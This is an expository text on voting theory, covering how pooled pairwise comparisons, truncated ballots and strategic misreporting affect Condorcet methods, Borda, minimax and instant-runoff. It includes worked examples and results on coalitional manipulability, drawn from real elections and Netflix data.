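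Pooled data do limit first-choice shares. Kim and colleagues observe that everyone who ranks an option first supports it in every comparison, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest share in any comparison. For the eleven voters with complete rankings, the upper limits are 6/11 for x, 5/11 for y and 4/11 for z. Because the shares add up to 1, x must have at least 2/11, which is its actual share. But six xyz voters, one yxz voter and four zyx voters would produce the same pairwise counts and give x a share of 6/11. From these counts alone, x's chance of winning under random dictatorship could be anything from 2 in 11 to 6 in 11.

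More options make the problem worse. If all comparisons among twenty responses are tied, a method that treats the responses alike must give each a probability of 5 per cent. Yet half the annotators might rank one response first and the other half rank it last. Kim and colleagues use this case to prove that, with m options, no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee every option more than 2/m of its first-choice share.

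Data that contain only pooled pairwise comparisons can rule out a strategyproof rule but still allow Condorcet-consistent ones. With three or more options and unrestricted preferences, random dictatorship is the only rule that is strategyproof and ex post efficient and treats all voters alike. It needs each voter's top choice, which pooled comparisons don't show, so no rule that uses only those comparisons has all three properties. Minimax and maximal lotteries, which are Condorcet-consistent, need only the pairwise margins.

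Some strategyproof rules remain. One draws two options and one voter at random, then elects whichever of the two options she prefers. Each option's chance is proportional to its Borda score, so with complete rankings the eleven voters would elect x with probability 13/33, y with 12/33 and z with 8/33. The rule is strategyproof because the drawn voter can only lose by naming the option she likes less. But it sometimes elects an option that everyone likes less than another that wasn't drawn. When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median rule is also strategyproof, and it elects the Condorcet winner, which is the median first choice.

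The obstacle to random dictatorship is pooling comparisons from different annotators, not asking about pairs. An annotator can identify her favourite of twenty responses in 19 comparisons by comparing two, keeping the one she prefers, comparing it with the next, and so on. Random dictatorship needs only one annotator's favourite, so developers could pick an annotator at random and ask only her the 19 questions. This works for a short list of responses, but not for everything a language model could write.

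Recording only the majority verdict on each pair can lose still more information. Lang and colleagues consider one voter who reports that she prefers a to b and leaves c uncompared. Suppose a faces c, and the winner then faces b. Option b can win only if c beats a and b beats c, but no ranking with a above b produces both results. The verdict "a beats b" alone does not rule them out, so b would wrongly appear to be a possible winner. For Condorcet winners, by contrast, the pairwise counts and the number of voters are enough to test for possible and necessary winners.

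### How many random comparisons are enough

Suppose x is the Condorcet winner and has the support of at least 1/2 + Δ of the voters against every rival. Developers show each pair k times, each time to a voter they draw at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the probability that x fails to win a majority of the k judgements against a given rival is at most e^(−2kΔ²). With m options, x has m − 1 rivals, so it wins all its sampled comparisons with probability at least 1 − δ if

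k ≥ ln((m − 1)/δ) / (2Δ²).

With sixteen responses, a lead of at least 55 to 45 in each of x's comparisons, and a permitted error of 5 per cent, k is 1,141. There are 120 pairs, so the total is 136,920 comparisons. If x's narrowest lead is only 51 to 49, the total rises to about 3.4 million. The total depends mainly on this narrowest lead, because halving Δ quadruples k.

Complete rankings are more efficient because each one covers all 120 pairs. A random sample of 1,141 rankings would give the same guarantee, though ranking sixteen responses takes far more effort than comparing two. For plurality, the number of ballots needed doesn't depend on the number of options, according to *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015).

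Developers can also get by with fewer comparisons if they choose each pair based on earlier results. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) describes a method that Procaccia published in 2008. It begins with a knockout tournament, in which the majority's choice from each pair advances. A Condorcet winner can't lose a match, so if one exists, it wins the tournament. The method then compares the tournament winner with the options it has not yet met. With sixteen options, the tournament takes 15 matches. The winner has met four opponents, which leaves 11 to check, so the total is 26 pairs instead of 120. At 1,141 random judgements per pair, the method needs 29,666 comparisons, and the 5 per cent error bound still holds.

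Comparisons between options that are not winners may reduce the number of judgements needed. Suppose x beats b by only 51 to 49, but c beats b by 90 to 10. By the same bound, showing that b is not the Condorcet winner takes about 1,600 times fewer judgements with c than with x. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, develop a procedure that uses such comparisons. It needs judgements both to find the informative pairs and to confirm the result. The procedure assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. Without that assumption, eliminating every option but one would not be enough, because the last one might also lose to another option.

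### Gaps that are not random

These bounds apply only if the people who answer are a random sample. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer x to y and 45 prefer y to x. If 60 per cent of x's supporters and 80 per cent of y's supporters report a preference between the two, the count is 33 for x and 36 for y, so y appears to win. Polling a million people at the same response rates wouldn't help, because x's share would still be about 48 per cent. The result reverses whenever y's supporters are more than about 1.22 times (55/45) as likely to answer as x's supporters.

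A difference of this size occurred in New York's 2025 primary, where Mamdani's supporters were about 1.65 times as likely as Cuomo's to rank a second candidate. Cuomo's supporters therefore had much less influence on comparisons among the other candidates.

Uneven coverage of the pairs is less serious for finding a Condorcet winner. If developers show some pairs more often than others but choose the annotators for each pair at random, every margin still tends to have the right sign. The Bradley–Terry fit is more sensitive to uneven coverage. In the earlier profile of three abc and two bca voters, it gives b the highest reward when all pairs are weighted equally. If annotators never compare b with c, the fit puts a first, because the data omit b's 5-to-0 win.

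### Truncation in real elections

Under instant-runoff, a ballot stops counting once every candidate on it has been eliminated. *Does ranked choice voting affect how many ballots are counted* reports that Burnett and Kogan (2015) found this happened to between 9.6 and 27.1 per cent of ballots in four local elections. These elections were atypical because all four winners finished without a majority of all the ballots cast.

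Researchers study the effect of short ballots by ignoring every ranking below a certain place and counting again. Kilgour, Grégoire and Foley (2020) did this mainly with simulated voters. When those voters had random preferences, keeping only the top two places changed the instant-runoff winner in about 20 per cent of elections with four candidates and 40 per cent of those with six, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation*. That later study repeated the exercise with 1,171 real elections and found much smaller effects.

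| Places counted on each ballot | Same instant-runoff winner as with the whole ballot | Condorcet winner elected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 98.8% |

The last column somewhat overstates how well instant-runoff does, because it leaves out 52 elections in which the Condorcet winner lost at every ballot length. Including them lowers the figure for one place from 77 to about 74 per cent. Longer ballots don't always help the Condorcet winner. In 21 elections, that candidate won at one length, lost at a longer one, and won again at a still longer one.

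*Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* reports that shorter ballots could have changed the outcome in a quarter of 168 real elections. This is close to the 26 per cent of the 1,171 elections in which the winner depended on ballot length. In most of those elections, the winner changed only when ballots had a single place, which turns instant-runoff into plurality. Limiting voters to three or more places therefore appears to matter little if they still rank their top choices in the same order. But a voter with three places might leave out a hopeless favourite to make room for a stronger candidate.

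These recounts also start from ballots that many voters had already left incomplete, so a candidate who lost because voters didn't bother to rank her second would not appear as the Condorcet winner in the data.

Moderate candidates are probably the most exposed to this, since they often depend on second-place rankings. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz simulated American elections with voters and candidates on a line from left to right, assuming that every voter ranked all four candidates. They found that Condorcet methods elected candidates much closer to the median voter than instant-runoff did. *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) used new models that allowed for partial ballots and other realistic behaviour, and the difference between the methods largely disappeared. The eleven-voter example shows how this can happen. Option x is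 between y and z on the line and wins with complete ballots, but only two voters rank it first. When the five y voters rank only their first choice, x loses the five votes that put it ahead of z, although no voter's opinion of x has changed.

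## Burying, truncating and abstaining

When five of the eleven voters write only y on their ballots, x can lose the election, and we can't tell from the ballots whether those voters were indifferent, hurried or voting strategically. Voters can vote strategically by burying, which puts a false comparison on the ballot, by truncating, which leaves true comparisons off it, or by abstaining, which withholds all of them.

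### Five voters who favour y

In the eleven-voter profile (five yxz, four zxy, two xyz), x beats y by 6 to 5, and both beat z by 7 to 4. The five voters who favour y already rank it first, so they can help it only by weakening x in its comparison with z.

Each voter who buries x by reporting yzx moves one vote from x to z in their pairwise contest. With two buriers, z beats x by 6 to 5, and x and y tie under minimax because each lost its worst defeat by 1 vote. With three, z beats x by 7 to 4. The margin of x's worst defeat is then 3 and that of y's is still 1, so minimax elects y.

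Two buriers are enough under the Borda rule, because each one takes a point from x and gives it to z. The totals go from 13 for x, 12 for y and 8 for z to 11, 12 and 10, so y wins. But if all five bury x, the totals are 8, 12 and 13, and z, the option they like least, wins. The five therefore need to agree on who will bury x.

A voter who truncates by reporting only y takes a vote from x without giving one to z, so she reduces x's margin over z by half as much as she would by burying x. Under minimax, all five must truncate for y to win. Then z beats x by 4 to 2, and the worst defeats are 1 for y, 2 for x and 3 for z.

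The result changes if minimax measures a defeat by the number of votes on the winning side. After all five truncate, x's worst defeat has 4 votes on the winning side, y's has 6 and z's has 7, so x wins. It is also the only possible Condorcet winner. Burying x still works if all five do it, because it raises the votes against x to 9.

This protection against truncation comes from the way the rule counts missing comparisons and doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Suppose everyone has a complete ranking, x is the Condorcet winner, and a group of voters who all prefer y to x truncate while everyone else reports in full. More than half of all voters prefer x to y, and none of them is in the group, so they all still rank x above y. Truncation can remove votes for x but can't add votes against it, so fewer than half of the voters rank any given rival above x. The worst defeat of y is therefore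 larger than that of x, and y can't win.

Counting winning votes instead of margins gives voters less reason to hide preferences, but it gives voters who really are indifferent more reason to invent them. Suppose the five have no preference between x and z and honestly report only y, their favourite. Minimax elects y if it uses margins and x if it uses winning votes. Under winning votes, three of the five could then elect y by claiming to prefer z to x.

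The Borda rule also needs a convention for ballots that rank only some of the options. *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (Narodytska and Walsh, 2014) describes three. Rounding up gives the ranked options their usual points and the others none. Rounding down gives one point to the last option ranked, two to the one above it, and so on, so a ballot that ranks one option gives it only one point. Averaging gives the ranked options their usual points and divides the remaining points equally among the others.

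| Rule and tactic | 1 voter | 2 voters | 3 voters | 4 voters | 5 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax by margins, burying | x | x and y tie | y | y | y |
| Minimax by margins, truncating | x | x | x | x and y tie | y |
| Minimax by winning votes, burying | x | x and y tie | y | y | y |
| Minimax by winning votes, truncating | x | x | x | x | x |
| Borda, burying | x and y tie | y | y | y and z tie | z |
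| Borda rounded up, truncating | x and y tie | y | y | y | y |
| Borda averaged, truncating | x | x and y tie | y | y | y |
| Borda rounded down, truncating | x | x | x | x | x and z tie |

With rounding up, truncating is better for the five than burying. Two of them can elect y by truncating, and z won't win if the others do the same, so they don't need to coordinate. Narodytska and Walsh report that the French Academy dropped the Borda rule partly because voters had learned to manipulate it by shortening their lists. Rounding down, which the Irish Green Party uses to elect its chair, removes this opportunity in the example because y loses as many points as x on every truncated ballot.

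Under instant-runoff, where y already wins, two of the four zxy voters can elect x by ranking it first, because z is then eliminated before x. Under plurality, all four would have to do this. The four can't elect z under minimax by burying x. If even one of them ranks x below y, y beats x by 6 to 5 and becomes the Condorcet winner.

### When a second choice hurts the first

Under minimax by margins, y wins if the five voters list only y, but x wins if they add x and z below it. Adding a lower choice to a ballot can therefore harm an option already on it, which violates the property Woodall (1997) calls later-no-harm in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*. Instant-runoff has this property because it counts a voter's second choice only after eliminating the first.

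Woodall proves that no Condorcet-consistent rule has this property. A smaller version of his example uses nine ballots. Two name only a, two name only b, and two name only c. The other three rank the options acb, bac and cba. Option b beats a, c beats b, and a beats c, each by 4 to 3, so the Condorcet criterion allows any of the three to win.

| Option the rule picks | Voters who may have truncated | Their sincere ranking | Condorcet winner if both rank in full |
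|---|---|---|---|
| a | the two who wrote a | abc | b |
| b | the two who wrote b | bca | c |
| c | the two who wrote c | cab | a |

Whichever option the rule picks, two voters could have obtained it by withholding their lower choices. They do not have to act together. Suppose the rule picks a, and the two abc voters change the winner from b to a by truncating their ballots one after the other. If the first truncation elects a, the first voter gains. Otherwise b or c wins, and the second voter, who prefers a to both, gains by truncating too.

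This tactic is usually called *sincere truncation*, because the preferences left on the ballot are sincere. According to *Susceptibility to Manipulation by Sincere Truncation*, Steven Brams introduced it to the literature in 1982, and he and Peter Fishburn returned to it in 1983 and 1984. The nine ballots show that every Condorcet-consistent rule that always picks one winner is vulnerable to it.

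Requiring complete ballots prevents truncation, but a voter's lower choices still affect the chances of their higher ones. Hugh Warren, a council member of the Electoral Reform Society, gives an example with 99 voters.

| Ranking | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 16 | 18 | 16 | 17 | 15 | 17 |

Here b beats a, a beats c and c beats b, each by 50 to 49. If the rule elects a, a single acb voter can make b the Condorcet winner by reporting abc instead. She then defeats her own first choice by changing the order of the other two.

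Woodall concludes that the Condorcet criterion is undesirable when voters may truncate, but his other main theorem weakens the case for that conclusion. It applies to rules that satisfy both later-no-harm and later-no-help, meaning that adding a lower choice never harms or helps a higher one. If such a rule also always elects from any set of options that a majority ranks above all the others, then raising an option on some ballots can make it lose. Instant-runoff is one such rule. A designer who gives up the Condorcet criterion for a rule of this kind, so that second choices can't harm first choices, therefore accepts another defect that voters may find just as odd.

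Later-no-harm also protects less than its name suggests. Electowiki's *Later-no-harm criterion* points out that it protects the options a voter has ranked higher, but not necessarily the voter. Suppose two voters rank abcd, four bcda, five cdba and six dcba under instant-runoff. If the first two write only a, the rule eliminates a and then b, and c beats d 9 to 6. If they rank all four, their ballots pass to b after a is eliminated and put b ahead of c. The rule then eliminates c, and d beats b 11 to 6. Option a loses either way, but by adding their lower choices the two voters get their last choice instead of their third.

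### Staying at home

A rule satisfies participation if no voter gets a better result by abstaining than by voting honestly. Brams and Fishburn found failures of this property in instant-runoff and called them the no-show paradox.

In the 2022 Alaska election, some voters would have got a result they preferred by abstaining. By Graham-Squire and McCune's counts, 34,049 voters ranked Palin first and Begich, the other Republican, above Peltola. If 5,164 of them had stayed at home, Palin would have had one fewer first-place vote than Begich and been eliminated instead of him. Begich would then have beaten Peltola, the actual winner, by 82,695 to 79,451.

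Abstaining doesn't help any of the eleven voters under minimax. If all five yxz voters abstain, z beats both x and y by 4 to 2 and becomes the Condorcet winner. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that minimax satisfies participation when there are three options and a fixed order for breaking ties. He also proved that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies it when there are four or more options and at least 25 voters.

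Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, found that the conflict begins at exactly 12 voters. They used the same kind of computer search as Lederer did for rankings, and turned its impossibility proof into one that people can check by hand.

Their proof starts with ten voters: two abdc, two dcab, three bdca and three cabd. Exchanging the names a and d, and also b and c, leaves this profile unchanged. We can therefore suppose that the rule elects a or b, since the argument for c or d is symmetric. Two abcd voters then join. By participation, joining can't give them a worse result, so a or b still wins.

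Suppose a Condorcet-consistent rule elects *a*, and no voter can gain by abstaining. Two voters with the ranking *bdca* then leave. They rank *a* last, so they would gain if any other option now won, and *a* must still win. Next, a voter with the ranking *acdb* joins. She ranks *a* first, so she would have done better by abstaining if *a* now lost, and *a* must win again. But *c* now beats every rival by 6 to 5, so the rule must elect *c*, which is a contradiction.

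Suppose instead that b wins among the twelve voters. If one dcab voter leaves, b must still win, because she ranks b last and any other winner would reward her for leaving. If two cabd voters then leave, the winner must be b or d, since electing a or c would reward them for leaving.

- If b wins, two badc voters join. They rank b first, so b must still win, but a is now the Condorcet winner.
- If d wins, one abcd voter, who ranks d last, leaves and three dcba voters join. Option d must still win, but b is now the Condorcet winner.

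Every case ends in a contradiction, and no step uses more than twelve voters. With more than four options, the extra ones can go at the bottom of every ballot.

For up to 11 voters and four options, the computer found a rule with both properties. The rule is a table that assigns a winner to each of 1,204,215 patterns of margins, and it picks a minimax winner in 99.8 per cent of them. Familiar rules can violate participation with fewer voters, minimax with seven and Kemeny's rule with four, however they break ties. A committee of eleven could in principle use the table, but nobody could explain its results except by looking them up.

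Allowing a rule to return several winners only slightly raises the number of voters at which the conflict begins. Brandt and colleagues show that it begins at 17 voters for optimists and 14 for pessimists. With lotteries, it begins at 12 if abstaining must never raise a voter's expected utility under any utilities that fit her ranking. They also cite positive results for definitions that leave more sets or lotteries uncompared.

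A related weakness affects voters who do turn out. Sanver and Zwicker (2009), in *One-way monotonicity as a form of strategy-proofness*, consider a voter who moves s from below t to above it on her ballot and so changes the winner from s to t. Rules that award points by ballot position never allow this, but Condorcet-consistent rules can.

By these theorems, there is some profile in which a voter gains by abstaining, but such profiles may be rare. A voter who misjudges when to abstain gives up her influence in the ordinary cases where voting helps. The paradox is probably more troubling in principle than in practice, since it is hard to tell people they would have done better not to vote.

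### Omissions, additions and reversals

The usual definition of strategyproofness assumes that each voter has a complete ranking. When voters may leave some pairs uncompared, a rule that picks one winner is strategyproof if no voter, by reporting a different set of comparisons, can replace the winner with an option she truly prefers to it. A change between two options she doesn't compare counts as neither a gain nor a loss.

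Kruger and Terzopoulou (2020), in *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences*, distinguish three ways a voter can misreport her preferences: omitting comparisons she holds, adding comparisons she doesn't hold, and flipping comparisons. In the eleven-voter profile, truncating omits the comparison of x with z, and burying flips it.

Scoring rules give each option points according to its place in the comparisons on each ballot and elect the option with the highest total. Such a rule resists a type of misreport exactly when, whenever a voter prefers option a to option b, no misreport of that type increases the points lead her ballot gives a over b.

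| Scoring rule | Points an option gets from one ballot | Misreports it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | one for each option it beats | none |
| Cumulative | none if it beats nothing; otherwise one, plus the points of every option it beats | omission |
| Veto | one if it beats anything | addition |
| Stepwise | one more than any option it beats, but the same as any option linked to it in a closed loop of comparisons | addition and flipping |

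With three options, cumulative scoring gives complete ballots their Borda points and gives y one point from a ballot that names only y. It therefore treats the five voters the same way as the Borda rule with rounding down, so truncating can't elect y, although y can still win if two of the voters bury.

Stepwise scoring resists two types of misreport, but it has a serious drawback. A complete ranking of three or more options links all of them in loops, so every option gets the same number of points. In the example with eleven voters, the rule therefore declares a three-way tie. If one yxz voter omits her comparison of x with z, the loop on her ballot disappears, y gains a point over both rivals, and y wins alone.

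No useful scoring rule resists both omission and addition. Suppose a ballot containing only "a over b" puts a ahead by δ points. If adding or removing other comparisons could increase a's lead, voters would do it, so the lead must be δ on every ballot that places a over b. Because the rule treats options alike, the same holds for every other pair. On a ballot that places a over b, b over c and a over c, option a leads b by δ and b leads c by δ, so a leads c by 2δ. But a must also lead c by δ, so δ must be zero. Similarly, Kruger and Terzopoulou prove that only the rule that always returns every option resists both omission and flipping.

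Their paper leaves open whether rules outside this family can do better. Minimax has a similar tension, since the five voters gain by omitting a comparison when defeats are measured by margins but can gain by adding one when defeats are measured by winning votes. A designer may have to decide which tactic is more likely. Kruger and Terzopoulou suggest that people often find it more acceptable to omit something than to state a falsehood, so omission may be more common. Omission also leaves a group that is collecting reviews or rankings without data it needs.

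If voters can misreport in any way, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again. In *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, Pini, Rossi and colleagues adapt the theorem's definitions to strict partial orders, which allow for people who can't compare some options, and prove that it still holds. A rule therefore can't escape the theorem by using these gaps to avoid conflicts between voters. Part of the reason is that voters may still submit complete rankings, so permitting partial ones only adds ways to misreport. The dictator in such results can be weak, meaning that at least one of her top options is always among the winners.

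### Finding a profitable ballot

Some researchers hope that voters won't manipulate a rule if working out how is too difficult. When ballots must be complete, deciding whether two voters can elect their favourite under the Borda rule is NP-hard, which means it is at least as difficult as a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case. Narodytska and Walsh study how hard such problems are when voters may truncate their ballots, assuming that the manipulators know every other ballot and win any tie.

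The Borda problem becomes trivial with rounding up, because the best ballot names only the favourite, but it stays NP-hard with rounding down or averaging. Short ballots change nothing under instant-runoff, because a group that can elect p with short ballots can also elect p with full ones. The group adds p after the options already listed, unless p is among them, and then adds the rest in any order.

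Under Copeland, a voter can sometimes elect her preferred option by truncating her ballot when no full ballot would elect it. Suppose three voters rank abcp, bcap and pcab, and a fourth wants p. Among the first three voters, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. If the fourth voter reports only p, this cycle remains and p ties with each of the other options. Every option then has as many wins as losses, and p wins the tie-break. A full ballot must also rank a, b and c, which breaks the cycle. If she reports pabc, for example, a no longer loses to c and finishes ahead of p. Finding the best ballot remains easy for one voter, whether or not she may truncate.

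Requiring longer ballots can prevent truncation. Narodytska and Walsh mention that voters for Tasmania's parliament must rank a minimum number of candidates, partly for this reason. With three candidates, a minimum of two settles the whole ranking. In the example with eleven voters, this requirement would stop the five from truncating under minimax, but they could still bury, which needs only three of them. It would also force anyone who really is indifferent between x and z to invent a preference.

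NP-hardness is a weak defence because it describes the worst case. Narodytska and Walsh also used a program to search samples of 32 or 64 ballots from real elections, sports results and surveys for the smallest group that could elect a chosen option under two versions of the Borda rule. They stopped any search that reached 1,000 seconds. The searches that finished took no more than about 92 seconds on average in any data set, even with 100 options.

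## How often manipulation succeeds and what a manipulator must know

A computer given all the other ballots can usually find a profitable misreport if there is one. Rules therefore differ mainly in how often such a misreport exists and how much a voter must know to find it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't distinguish rules that are manipulable at very few profiles from rules that are manipulable at most of them.

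### Groups that could have changed the result

A rule is coalitionally manipulable at a sincere profile if some group of voters could get a winner they all prefer by misreporting together while everyone else votes honestly. Its rate of coalitional manipulability is the share of profiles where this is possible. Researchers calculate the rate for collections of real ballots or for profiles drawn at random from a stated model.

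Researchers study groups of voters because one voter almost never decides a large election, whereas a fixed share of the voters keeps its power as the electorate grows. A group with a fixed number of members loses power. According to *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026), Lirong Xia showed in 2023 that if at most B of n voters can coordinate, their chance of manipulating the election successfully is roughly proportional to B/√n. With a hundred times as many voters, the same group is therefore about a tenth as likely to succeed.

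In the 2022 Alaska election, the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich above Peltola could have elected Begich if enough of them had stayed at home. They could also have elected him with half as many voters, only 2,582, by ranking him first. Such a group matters even if nobody organises it. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie (2016) point out in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?* that voters who later discover that their honest ballots worked against them may regret those ballots and doubt the result.

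The measure is crude, though. It counts a profile as manipulable even if the group would need 40 per cent of the voters, exact knowledge of every ballot and opponents who don't respond. It also doesn't distinguish a misreport that elects the Condorcet winner, as in Alaska, from one that defeats it.

### Adding the Condorcet criterion to another rule

Any rule can be made Condorcet-consistent by amending it to elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise use the original rule. Black's rule, for example, is the Borda rule with this amendment. Durand and his co-authors prove that if the original rule meets one condition, as most rules do, the amended rule is coalitionally manipulable only at profiles where the original was too. This holds even though voters can now gain by burying a Condorcet winner so that the original rule applies.

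The condition is that any group of more than half the voters can elect any option, whatever ballots the other voters cast. The group may see those ballots before choosing its own.

Plurality, instant-runoff and every Condorcet-consistent rule meet the condition because the group only has to rank c first. Under the Borda rule, the group may also have to choose its lower rankings carefully. Suppose five of eleven voters rank d first, e second and c last. If the other six rank c first, e second and d last, c gets 12 points, e gets 11 and d gets 10.

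Antiplurality, which elects the option with the fewest last places, does not meet the condition. If five of eleven voters put c last, the other six can elect c only by giving each of its rivals at least five last places. With two rivals, they would need ten last-place votes but have only six. A dictatorship also fails the condition, as does a rule that keeps the status quo unless two-thirds of voters rank something else first. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because a rule that always elects a is never manipulable but, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, becomes manipulable once it is amended to elect Condorcet winners.

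The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the amended rule is manipulable at a sincere profile where the original rule is not, and let x be the original rule's winner there.

1. No option beats x. If a majority preferred y to x, that majority could elect y under the original rule, which would then be manipulable.
2. No option other than x can therefore be the Condorcet winner, so the amended rule elects x as well.
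3. Now a group misreports, and the amended rule elects y, which every member prefers to x. At least half of all voters do not prefer y to x, and they keep their honest ballots. So y still doesn't beat x and isn't the Condorcet winner of the reported profile. The amended rule can have elected y only by falling back on the original rule.
4. The same misreports therefore change the original rule's winner from x to y. The original rule was manipulable after all.

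### Resistant Condorcet winners

Durand and colleagues define a resistant Condorcet winner to find out when the amendment makes a rule strictly less manipulable. This is an option x such that, for any two rivals, more than half of all voters prefer x to both. With three options, x must be the first choice of a majority. With more options, x can be resistant with far fewer first places. Suppose one of nine voters ranks a first, two voters rank each of b, c, d and e first, and these eight all rank a second. For any two rivals, five voters prefer a to both, so a is resistant.

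No group can defeat a resistant Condorcet winner under any Condorcet-consistent rule. To replace x with y, the group's members must all prefer y to x. For any third option z, a majority of voters prefer x to both y and z. These voters are outside the group and keep their ballots, so x still beats z. If a Condorcet winner is not resistant, some group can create a profile with no Condorcet winner and benefit under at least one Condorcet-consistent rule.

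Plurality and instant-runoff fail to elect *a* in the nine-voter profile. Seven voters prefer *a* to whichever option wins instead, and they could elect *a* by ranking it first. The amended versions elect *a*, and no group of voters can change that. Durand and his co-authors use a larger example to prove that plurality, instant-runoff, Borda and several other rules become strictly less manipulable once amended, at least for some numbers of voters and options.

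With three options, the original and amended versions of instant-runoff are manipulable at exactly the same profiles, ties aside. Whenever supporters of another option y could keep the Condorcet winner from winning under instant-runoff, they can do so under the amended rule by also burying it. If there is no Condorcet winner, a majority can manipulate either version to replace the winner. In the eleven-voter profile (five yxz, four zxy, two xyz), x is the Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff elects y, but two zxy voters can elect x by ranking it first. The amended rule elects x, but two yxz voters can elect y by burying x. Both rules therefore count as manipulable at this profile, although manipulation helps the Condorcet winner only under instant-runoff.

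A designer who wants as few manipulable profiles as possible, and accepts rules that an informed majority can control, therefore loses nothing by considering only Condorcet-consistent rules. But not every such rule is hard to manipulate. Black's rule, for example, is no more manipulable than Borda but may be far more manipulable than instant-runoff.

The theorem needs care when voters may leave options tied. In one example with five voters, three have the preferences abc, bca and cab, the fourth ranks a and c tied above b, and the fifth ranks b above a and c, which are tied. One rule elects a unless more than half of all voters prefer some other option to each of its rivals. Only two voters prefer b to a and only two prefer c to a, so no voter can get an option she prefers to a by misreporting. A second rule elects any option with a positive margin over every rival, and otherwise elects a.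 The sincere ballots form a cycle, so a still wins, but the bca voter can report cba. Then c beats b by 3 to 2 and a by 2 to 1, so she gets c instead of a, her last choice.

Durand and his co-authors show that the theorem still holds if the amendment applies only when one option beats every rival with the support of more than half of all voters. Konczak and Lang use the same test for a necessary Condorcet winner, and Begich failed it in Alaska. When ballots are truncated, a designer may therefore have to choose between the theorem's guarantee and electing every Condorcet winner identified by the reported margins.

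### Simulated elections

In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) compared 54 rules in simulated elections with three candidates. They took preferences from two surveys, two models that place voters and candidates in a space of political positions, and two standard models of random preferences. For each election and rule, they checked whether any group could gain by misreporting its preferences. Instant-runoff (which they call Hare) and its Condorcet amendment (Condorcet-Hare) were the most resistant of the non-dictatorial rules, and the results changed little across the sources of preferences.

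When voters were honest, most rules elected the candidate with the highest total utility about equally often, though a few, such as plurality and random dictatorship, did poorly. Choosing a rule that resists manipulation therefore seems to lower this rate only slightly, if at all.

An earlier study by Green-Armytage, *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (2013), compared eight rules under three models. Instant-runoff was again the least vulnerable, and Borda was among the most vulnerable. *Four Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods for Single-Winner Elections*, also by Green-Armytage, examines four other ways to combine instant-runoff with pairwise comparisons. These methods also resist strategy relatively well, and they always elect a member of the Smith set. One of them, Benham's method, repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places until one option beats every other remaining option.

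### Why instant-runoff does well

Instant-runoff can fail to elect a Condorcet winner and can make an option lose because it gained support, so its resistance to manipulation by groups is surprising. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, explains this resistance with a simple model. With probability θ, a voter has a fixed ranking that is the same for everyone. Otherwise, the voter's ranking is drawn uniformly at random. Let x be the top option in the fixed ranking.

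In a large electorate, x's share of first places among any k remaining options is about

θ + (1 − θ)/k,

which is above the average share, 1/k, whenever θ is positive. Now suppose a group tries to elect y. The voters who rank x above everything left in the race, including y, have no reason to join, so x keeps its above-average share in every round in which y survives. Instant-runoff only eliminates the option with the lowest share, so x cannot go out before y. Durand calls an option with an above-average share in every such subset a *super Condorcet winner*. The argument also protects the Condorcet amendment of instant-runoff and hybrids such as Benham's.

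Minimax needs more agreement among voters to resist manipulation. To elect y, the voters who prefer y to x bury x by ranking it below a third option z. Only voters who prefer x to both y and z then still support x against z, and their share is θ + (1 − θ)/3. The share who prefer y to x is (1 − θ)/2. When θ is above 1/7, the first share is larger, so x's worst defeat remains smaller than y's and the attempt fails.

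In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) gives formulas for the threshold value of θ for all the standard rules that use rankings. As the electorate grows, the probability that a group can manipulate a rule tends to 0 if θ is above that rule's threshold and to 1 if it is below.

| Rule | Three options | Five options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff, with or without the Condorcet amendment | 0% | 0% | 0% |
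| Plurality with a runoff between the top two | 0% | 9% | 15% |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze (beat path) | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Kemeny, Nanson | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Black | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Plurality | 14% | 23% | 29% |
| Borda | 25% | 50% | 73% |

No Condorcet-consistent rule has a threshold above 25 per cent, because x is a resistant Condorcet winner beyond that point. The Borda rule gets steadily worse as options are added, because manipulators can put more options between their favourite and the one they bury.

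### Tests on real preferences

The model is not very realistic, since only one ranking is more popular than the rest, but it predicts the order of the rules on real data fairly well. Durand tested it on 11,215 profiles based on Netflix ratings, with 3 to 11 options and 1,000 to 91,880 voters, and on 10,044 profiles based on political elections from FairVote, with 3 to 11 candidates and 1,560 to 299,107 voters.

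| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles with a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| Profiles with a super Condorcet winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |
| Profiles where no group can manipulate instant-runoff | 95.87% | 96.30% |

Instant-runoff is therefore manipulable in about 4 per cent of the profiles in each collection. By the theorem on adding the Condorcet criterion, its amended version is manipulable in no more profiles than the original, and it elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. In the Netflix data, instant-runoff is manipulable in less than 12 per cent of profiles for every number of options.

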